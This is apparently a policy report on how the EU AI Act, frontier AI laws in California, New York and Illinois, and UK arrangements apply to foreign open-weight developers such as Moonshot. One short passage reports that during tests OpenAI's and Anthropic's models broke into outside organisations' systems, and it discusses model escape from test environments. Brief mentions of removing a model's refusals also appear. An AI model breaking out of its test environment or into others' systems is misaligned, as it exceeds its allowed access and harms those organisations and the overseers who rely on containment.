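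The Commission could still collect an unpaid fine years later. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the offence if the offence was continuous. Each formal step, even an information request, restarts this period, normally up to a total of ten years. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect, and each attempt to do so restarts that period too. A laboratory that ignored a fine in 2027 might therefore have to deal with it when opening a Paris office in 2031.

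However, it is unclear whether a company would owe more the longer it stays silent. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators charge for each day a company fails to comply, but sets no rate for them.

### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Signing the voluntary Code of Practice is one sign that a developer intends to cooperate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the full signatories as of September 2026. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that concerns misuse. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent were not on the list.

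Refusing to sign the code does not break the Act or remove any duty under it. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, and has told other companies to expect more requests for information and to give more detail. Signing can also help a company facing a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

These incentives work on a company like Meta, which has a large European business and will have to deal with the Commission anyway. They do much less to persuade a laboratory that does not plan to answer the Commission's letters, since the threat of more letters gives it little reason to comply.

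### What the AI Office had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. He infers that the office now expects providers to have their documents ready and a representative in place.

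Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She said the copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. Chinese laboratories that had ignored the office would fit that description, but there is no public confirmation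 that any received a letter.

The office has since pressed two American companies harder. During tests that summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's got into the systems of three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent both companies requests after it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported a demand for further details, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

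These are formal steps against providers from outside the EU, but both companies have offices and many paying customers in Europe. The office has also started with a legally uncertain case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

Much less is known about DeepSeek. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document showing that the AI Office was closely monitoring the company over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. McNeil also names DeepSeek among the companies that 38 additional staff would monitor. DeepSeek does not have to respond to monitoring, which has no legal effect by itself. By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly announced any formal step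 against DeepSeek. It also had not publicly announced an evaluation, a required measure or a fine against any provider under these powers.

### Staff and leverage

Many critics blame a shortage of staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times count of about 40 staff in the office's AI safety unit. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The office does have outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

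Even with 160 people, the office could not seize a bank account in Beijing, but more staff would help with some of the other problems created by a laboratory with no European presence. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report about their training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those reports. If a laboratory reports nothing, the office has to gather all of that information itself.

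The case for optimism is that a single body enforces the rules and that companies value the European market. Christoph argues that a single enforcer avoids the delays and inconsistencies of data-protection law, which 27 countries enforce separately. He points to the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, all of which had a European business to protect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks platforms began to take the law more seriously.

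Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, also owns AliExpress, so it has European sales that it would not want to risk by ignoring a regulator's letter. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable shopping business in Europe. A smaller laboratory could still lose more by leaving the European market than by paying a fine. A company with a turnover of €200 million, a tenth of it from Europe, would lose €20 million a year by leaving, against a maximum fine of €15 million.

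That leverage works best on companies that want European revenue. A laboratory that publishes weights mainly to win users loses much less by leaving, because Europeans can still download its models.

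## Compute, revenue and location triggers in US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers, and a company in Beijing can fall under all three without having an office in America. Coverage depends on the compute used to train its model, the revenue of the company and its sister companies and, in New York, where the model is available or running.

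California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The rewritten law closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using "the same core regulatory template."

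The table compares the enacted texts of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line for a frontier model | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for a large frontier developer | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
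| Do affiliates' revenues count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Territorial link | None in the text | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | None in general, but the filing duty applies only to activity in the state |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Short transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower section | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
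| Extra duties of large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; report to the state on risks from internal use | Same, plus a filing every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus a yearly filing, a fee and a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for not filing | Same as New York |
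| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for filings | Attorney General; the state emergency agency for filings |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

### The compute line

The compute threshold is meant to identify the most capable models before anyone has tested them. Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, so they learn early whether the law will apply. The total includes compute used for the original run and for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer.

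The compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It excludes any model that comes close to the leading ones with much less compute, whether through better methods or through training on a stronger model's answers. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, but none of the three state laws gives a regulator that power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. New York's new office can require more reporting, though the Act does not expressly let it change the compute threshold.

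California's lawmakers acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

People who alter someone else's model also fall outside these laws. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a frontier model. Removing Kimi K3's refusals might take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the threshold is about 17 million times higher.

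### The revenue line and affiliates

The $500 million revenue threshold exempts young companies from the most expensive duties. California's findings mention that the law aims not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained an enormous model can be at the frontier with almost no sales, which puts it above the compute threshold but below the revenue one.

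The laws also count only revenue from the preceding calendar year. A start-up that earns $200 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2029, and it could release several generations of models before then.

A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling parent with it. A conglomerate therefore cannot avoid the revenue trigger by moving its AI researchers into a subsidiary with no sales. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. That seems right only for investors that control the developer, since the definition depends only on control. For example, Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, but Alibaba's revenue would count towards Moonshot's total only if Alibaba controlled Moonshot.

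Corporate structure could matter more for compute than for revenue, because the laws add up affiliates' revenue but do not expressly add up their compute. One subsidiary might pre-train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and hand it to another, which uses a further 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The finished model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has exceeded it alone. New York and Illinois partly address this by defining "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. California's chapter on frontier AI has no such definition, although a court might well treat the two companies as one.

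### A published framework instead of required safeguards

The central duty in all three laws is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it releases a frontier model.

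The laws require a developer to describe how it approaches matters such as refusal training, monitoring, account bans and restricted access, but they don't require any of these measures or set a minimum standard for the approach. A developer could comply by writing that it will publish the weights of any model that passes one modest refusal test, and then doing so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as one of disclosure and transparency.

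A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so promising more increases its legal risk. Publication encourages developers to promise more, because customers, journalists and rival laboratories can read the document. New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. The auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 will examine whether a developer has met the law's requirements and how good its internal controls are, but they will not have to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough.

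New York's legislature passed a much stricter version of the law in June 2025. It required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm and banned them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul said the agreed changes would add published frameworks with standardised criteria. The rewritten law requires the frameworks but omits the safeguards duty and the deployment ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones.

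The laws also cover fewer kinds of misuse than their subject suggests. A framework must address "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Biological misuse fits this definition well, but an attack in which a hacker directs a model step by step through a hospital's network seems to fall outside it, because a human is overseeing the attack and the damage would rarely reach $1 billion.

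The definition lets developers disregard the risk from publicly available information only if that information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous advice on weapons by pointing to a downloadable model that gives the same advice.

### What smaller frontier developers still owe

A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue has to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, but it does not have to include test results.

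The developer must also report critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and must not make materially misleading statements about such risks. In California and Illinois, it may not silence or punish employees responsible for handling safety incidents when they report a serious danger. These duties relate more directly to misuse, but the duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone badly wrong. Reportable incidents also include unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but this would rarely apply to an open-weight model, because its licence normally authorises anyone to modify it.

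The three laws impose civil penalties for these failures only on large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no report and conceals an incident faces no fine under them. An employee in California can sue over retaliation, and a court can award legal fees. A state's lawyers might also sue under a general statute, such as California's law against unlawful business practices. It is unclear whether courts would allow that, since the legislature appears to have deliberately excluded smaller companies from the penalties.

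### Where the model has to be

SB 53 has no clause linking its duties to California. Read literally, it covers a laboratory that trains a model in Texas and serves it only to Texans. Illinois's law is mostly the same, except that a large frontier developer needs to file a disclosure statement only if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois.

New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This test is usually simple for a hosted model. A company that sells API access to a bank in Manhattan, for example, has deployed its model there. For an open-weight model released by a company in Hangzhou, the test depends on whether putting the files on the internet counts as deploying the model in New York.

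Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, so publishing weights is clearly some kind of deployment. The law makes an exception for giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a developer would struggle to rely on this if its licence lets anyone put the model in a commercial product.

The location of the deployment is harder to determine. The developer can argue that it acted in China, where it uploaded the files, and that a New Yorker's decision to download them is not the developer's conduct. The state can reply that the developer made the model available to that New Yorker, so the deployment took place at least partly in New York. The state's case is somewhat stronger if the developer used Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York City, even if the files are stored elsewhere.

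The word "operating" may allow New York to apply the RAISE Act to a foreign developer whose model has even one user in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* paraphrases the clause as covering models "operated" in the state, which suggests that a particular party has to operate them. The statute itself covers models that are operating there. If a Brooklyn start-up runs downloaded weights on its own computers, the model is operating in New York, regardless of who put it there.

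A court might not accept such a broad result. The law's filing rule applies to large developers that themselves develop, deploy or operate a model in the state, and a judge could decide that lawmakers meant the whole law to cover only the developer's own conduct. No court has ruled on this, because the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The better reading is probably that weights offered to everyone, under a licence that New Yorkers can use, are deployed partly in New York. Even on that reading, the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new model, so weights published in 2026 may never need one.

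### The distillation clause that New York dropped

One weakness of a compute threshold is that distillation can give a fairly small model much of a larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as originally introduced in March 2025, addressed this with a second definition of a frontier model, which covered models made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million.

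The version that passed in June, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), added the condition that the distilled model itself had to have cost more than $5 million in compute.

This rule would have missed most cheap imitators, although it appears to be aimed at them. The June version put duties only on a "large developer," defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. If a start-up had spent $6 million distilling an American model, the result would have counted as a frontier model, but the start-up would have had no duties until it had trained sixteen more at the same cost. The March version used the same $100 million total but applied slightly earlier, because a company whose next training run would take it past that total had to write and publish a safety protocol before starting the run.

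The definition also required the teacher model to be larger than the student, and the student to have similar or equivalent capabilities. Kimi K3 is so large that it might be bigger than any model whose answers Moonshot used. Developers seldom publish the sizes of hosted models, so the comparison would have been hard to prove in court.

The March 2026 rewrite replaced New York's definitions with California's, which do not mention distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law does not cover distilled models as such. A distilled model is covered only if it exceeds 10^26 FLOP itself.

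The removal spared the big American laboratories, which had already spent enough to be large developers and would have had to apply their safety protocols to their smaller distilled models too. It also spared any well-funded imitator that had spent over $100 million on distilled models without training one with more than 10^26 FLOP. Some Chinese laboratories may be among these imitators, but the public evidence on what they spent and whose outputs they used is incomplete.

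### Four developers

A laboratory in San Francisco with $5 billion in revenue and a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train would owe every duty in California now, most of those in New York and Illinois from January 2027, and the rest in 2028. If its framework promised to hold back any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until outside testers had approved the safeguards, and it released one early, California could seek $1 million. Once all three laws fully apply, the fines for one first violation in each state would total $3 million, or 0.06% of the company's revenue. That amount is trivial, but the company would also have to defend a public lawsuit about a broken safety promise, which its employees, investors and customers nearby would notice.

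A start-up in Shanghai with $200 million in revenue has trained a model of similar size. It is a frontier developer, so all three laws formally apply to it if it offers the model to New Yorkers. It should publish the short transparency report and tell the states about critical incidents. It does not have to publish a framework, summarise any risk assessment, hire an auditor or file its details with New York. If it ignores its duties, the states cannot fine it under these laws, and the same would be true of a San Francisco start-up with the same revenue.

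Among Chinese developers, these laws could affect the conglomerates most, provided that one of their models crosses the compute threshold. Alibaba and Tencent both have revenues far above $500 million, and the laws count the revenue of every company in the group. If Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a large frontier developer even if it gave the model away and earned nothing from it. It would then have to produce a framework and risk summaries and, in Illinois, undergo a yearly audit. Alibaba also runs a cloud business with data centres in the United States, so it has assets there against which a state could enforce its law.

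Kimi K3 probably falls below the states' compute threshold, although it nearly matches leading American models on some tests. Public estimates of its main training run range from about 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, between a tenth and a quarter of the threshold. If those estimates are roughly right, K3 is not a frontier model under the California, New York or Illinois laws, and Moonshot has no obligations for it under them, regardless of the company's revenue, its location or how many Americans download the weights. EU law probably classifies K3 as a model with systemic risk.

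Today's Chinese open-weight models fall outside the state laws more because of the compute threshold than because their developers are abroad. A legislature could lower the threshold or let a regulator designate models by capability, but it would then face the problem of enforcing the law abroad.

### Suing a company in Beijing

A state can apply its law to a foreign developer only if a court has power over that developer (personal jurisdiction). The US Constitution normally requires that a company based elsewhere has deliberately formed links with the state and that the claim relates to those links. For a claim under state law, links with the United States as a whole are not enough.

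In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against a British manufacturer. The company had sold its metal-cutting machines through an American distributor but had not specifically targeted New Jersey. A laboratory that uploads model weights to a public repository, where someone in Buffalo finds them, could make a similar argument. New York's law might cover the model because it operates in Buffalo, yet the state's courts might have no power over its developer.

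The argument gets weaker if the laboratory does business with people in the state. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a Californian shopper to sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California over tracking software on his phone. The court rejected Shopify's objection that it treated shoppers everywhere alike. A Chinese company that sells API access to thousands of Californians, takes their payments and keeps their data would have trouble distinguishing its case from Shopify's. A company that only publishes model weights has a much better defence.

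The state also has to deliver the lawsuit. China does not accept service by post under the Hague Service Convention, the treaty on sending court papers abroad, so the papers would have to go through its government. That can take many months, and officials might refuse, arguing that a claim for a state penalty is not a civil or commercial matter. If the laboratory never appears, the court can rule without it, but the laboratory could later challenge the judgment if the court lacked jurisdiction.

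### Collecting the penalty

A Chinese court is no more likely to enforce a Californian penalty than a European fine, so California would have to find money it could collect without a Chinese court's help. If Moonshot had revenue-sharing agreements with hosting companies in California, and one of its later models crossed the compute threshold, the state might be able to intercept those payments after winning a judgment, but it could not do this to a laboratory that charges nobody.

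The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum for a company of about that size is 3%. A large frontier developer that refuses to file with New York's office owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The state could raise the total by counting several failures as separate violations, but not by enough to make a large company comply if it had no other reason to.

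The RAISE Act also forbids large developers from deploying a frontier model in New York without a current filing, but the only penalties for doing so are financial. None of the three laws expressly authorises a regulator to order the withdrawal of a model, including a foreign one, and none imposes duties on Hugging Face or on cloud companies that host someone else's weights.

New York's office and Illinois's emergency agency will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed. A bank or hospital choosing a model could see that a well-known laboratory is missing. It could not tell from the list whether the laboratory is breaking the law or was never subject to it, because the list does not cover smaller developers or models below the compute threshold.

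### Limits on state power over trade

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states and with other countries. Courts have long held that this also limits what states can do, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favour local businesses over outsiders or burden outside trade far more than the local benefits justify.

The three frontier laws treat a developer in Beijing like one in San Francisco, so discrimination is a weak objection. The Supreme Court has also made it harder to win on the objection that a state law affects conduct outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it held that a law is not invalid merely because it changes how people behave elsewhere, and upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the affected farms were in other states.

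But the pork law regulated sales in California, and SB 53 contains no comparable link. MultiState suggests that New York's scope clause could help the RAISE Act survive a challenge on these grounds. California would probably have to rely on judges to read a similar limit into its law. They have reason to, because California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. SB 53 therefore has a narrower reach in practice than its lack of a location limit suggests. Neither point matters much to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which all have their headquarters in California.

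State laws that affect foreign trade face an additional limit, because the federal government needs to deal with other countries with one voice. The Supreme Court struck down a Californian property tax on Japanese shipping containers partly for this reason in 1979, but in 1994 it upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies after Congress had declined to stop it. A neutral rule that also covers Chinese laboratories is probably safe, but a state law aimed at them would be far riskier, especially if it conflicted with federal sanctions. In 2000 the Court invalidated a Massachusetts law against companies doing business with Burma that had conflicted with federal sanctions.

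### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which would be true even without that clause.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development, a category that almost certainly includes all three frontier laws.

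In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill with Trahan among its sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would create national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

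In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes how EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested each federal preemption effort since then. EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot erase state laws, but it goes a little far in saying the same of agencies. Agency rules can override state law when Congress has given the agency authority over the subject, though no federal statute clearly gives an agency that authority over frontier models.

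The dispute over federal preemption was still open on 2 December, when a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate argued about it on a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. SB 53 remains in force for now, and developers have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January.

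A federal law could solve some of the states' problems with foreign developers. Under federal law, a court can often count a foreign company's links with the whole country, so a laboratory with customers scattered across fifty states could no longer argue that it had targeted none of them. The dormant Commerce Clause would not apply either, because it restrains only the states. But much would depend on the triggers Congress chose. A compute line of 10^26 FLOP would probably still not cover K3, and duties that grow with a developer's size could again be light for a small company with a very capable model. If Congress suspended the state laws without replacing them, the developers in San Francisco would lose most of their legal duties, while Moonshot's position would hardly change.

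## Voluntary oversight in the UK and the US federal government

In early December 2026, neither UK law nor US federal law required a developer to test a frontier model for misuse before releasing it. Both governments still reviewed some of the strongest models, with their developers' agreement.

### The UK law that never came

In July 2024 the UK's new Labour government promised legislation on developers of the most powerful AI models (Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). No bill followed. The government's programme for the next session, announced in May 2026, did not include one either (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

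The UK government prefers to regulate most AI "at the point of use," its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so a bank that uses a model answers to the financial regulator and a hospital to the health regulator. This approach does little about misuse, because no regulator oversees a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's systems.

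Two parliamentary committees have criticised the gap. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the law does not target the companies that create and shape AI systems. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps. Three of them are that the government has no statutory power to access a model or halt its deployment, that developers don't have to report incidents, and that safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, which include published weights.

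On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered four principles, including independent checks on how developers manage risk. According to the transcript that the committee's chair published (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), he called them the start of a conversation about global guardrails. He also wanted developers to keep models in the hands of "good actors," which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of the most capable models.

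Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He worried that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated alone, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). Byrne responds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds's argument has some force for hosted models, since OpenAI or Anthropic could decline to offer a new one in Britain. It has much less for open-weight models, because Moonshot cannot take Kimi K3 away from British users who have already downloaded it. But Parliament would also struggle to make Moonshot comply with a testing law, so the law would mostly bind companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Reynolds fears losing.

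### The cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as energy, health and drinking water, could change this. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a first step, to be followed by secondary legislation and a consultation.

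In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause reaches much further. If a British energy company used an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if the developer refused. Smith thinks this could apply even to a product built on an open-weight model.

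That would be the UK's first real power over frontier developers, but it would depend on the model's role in an essential service, not on its capabilities. Moonshot might not know that a British power company was running K3, and it could ignore a British order as easily as a European one. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, developers will have few new duties until ministers write the detailed rules.

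### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 already binds some AI services, though Parliament wrote it for social media and search engines. Providers must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on their services and, if children can use those services, the risk of content harmful to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act.

RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) summarises Ofcom's position that the Act covers a chatbot only if it works as a user-to-user service or a search service, or publishes pornography. A search service lets people search more than one website or database.

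| How someone uses the model | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot on a social network, where users see each other's results | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service |
| A chatbot that searches across many websites | Yes, as a search service |
| A chatbot that generates pornographic material | Yes, under the rules for pornography providers |
| A standalone chatbot that answers one person and does none of these things | No, under the original definitions |
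| Downloaded weights on that person's own computer | No |

Oddly, the same model can be covered on a social network but not in a standalone app, as happened with Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X, the social network on which people had used Grok to make sexualised images. In early February Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

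The government promised on 16 February to close this loophole. Pinsent Masons reported that the government would amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could require other chatbots to protect users from illegal content. The bill became law that spring and, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, amended the online safety regime directly. But the power the government had asked for has no effect on a chatbot until ministers use it.

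Extending the Act to every chatbot would still do little about the worst kinds of misuse. Its duties concern illegal content, and its priority offences include terrorism and fraud but not computer hacking. The Act could cover instructions for a terrorist attack, but a chatbot that privately wrote intrusion code for one customer probably would not breach it.

### How the Act reaches services abroad

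A company with no British office can still fall under the Online Safety Act if its service has links with the UK. Any one of three links is enough:

- The service has a significant number of UK users.
- The UK is one of its target markets.
- People in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content creates a material risk of significant harm to them.

A Chinese chatbot that searches the web and has many British users would meet the first test, even if its developer has never advertised in Britain. The third test could cover a small but dangerous service. The Online Safety Act shows that Parliament can make laws that apply to foreign companies, although the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes leading American and Chinese developers as outside the UK's "jurisdictional reach." The difficulty is enforcing such laws against companies abroad.

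Ofcom can demand information from a provider and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If the provider ignores Ofcom, the regulator can ask a court for orders against other companies. A service restriction order requires businesses such as payment processors and advertisers to stop working with the service. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to restrict access to it in the UK.

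These orders matter because foreign companies do ignore Ofcom. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer an information request. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. An order against a British internet provider avoids that problem, since the provider has no reason to defy a British court.

### Weights on a user's own computer

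If someone in Leeds runs K3 on a private machine, the Act has no provider to regulate, because the model answers questions without an internet service, a search engine or another user who might see the result. A court could not usefully order anyone to block the service either, because the user has no connection or payments to cut off.

A company that uses the same weights to run a public chatbot may become a regulated provider, but Moonshot would not become one merely by training the model.

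The criminal law still applies to the user, and breaking into a computer is an offence with or without AI. In the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Parliament also made it a crime to possess AI tools optimised to create images of child sexual abuse, including on a private computer. That offence doesn't cover a general-purpose model that someone has trained to stop refusing requests, and the police would normally discover such a model only after seizing the computer.

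Members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Such powers could work on a data centre in Britain, but they would not help with thousands of copies of a system on computers that the government cannot find.

### The AI Security Institute

The UK influences frontier developers mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that has more than 100 technical specialists. It tests what models can do and how well their safeguards work. It is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, order changes or stop a release.

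AISI tests models before and after release through what Narayan (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) calls "voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers." It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. A year later, Parliament's business committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI. All four are American-owned, but Google DeepMind is based in London, where a British law would be easy to enforce.

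The UK government has to renegotiate its access to new models. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to retain access, and that AISI was testing new models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British officials therefore need the goodwill of the US government as well as of the developers. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator.

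When a model's weights are published, AISI can download them without anyone's consent and, like the EU's AI Office, test the model with its refusals removed. A later section covers what such tests have found.

The drawback of downloading K3 to test it is that AISI must wait until everyone else can download it too. AISI can then warn hospitals and software companies what to prepare for, but Moonshot can only improve the next version. With a hosted model, AISI can report a weakness before release and the developer can fix it. To test an open-weight model while its developer could still hold it back, AISI would need the developer's cooperation.

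### The federal review in Washington

The US government set up its own voluntary review in the summer of 2026, after an executive order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* interprets the order as a claim by the state to see and assess models before anyone else. The White House took two months to finish the framework for the review. It completed the framework in August but did not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

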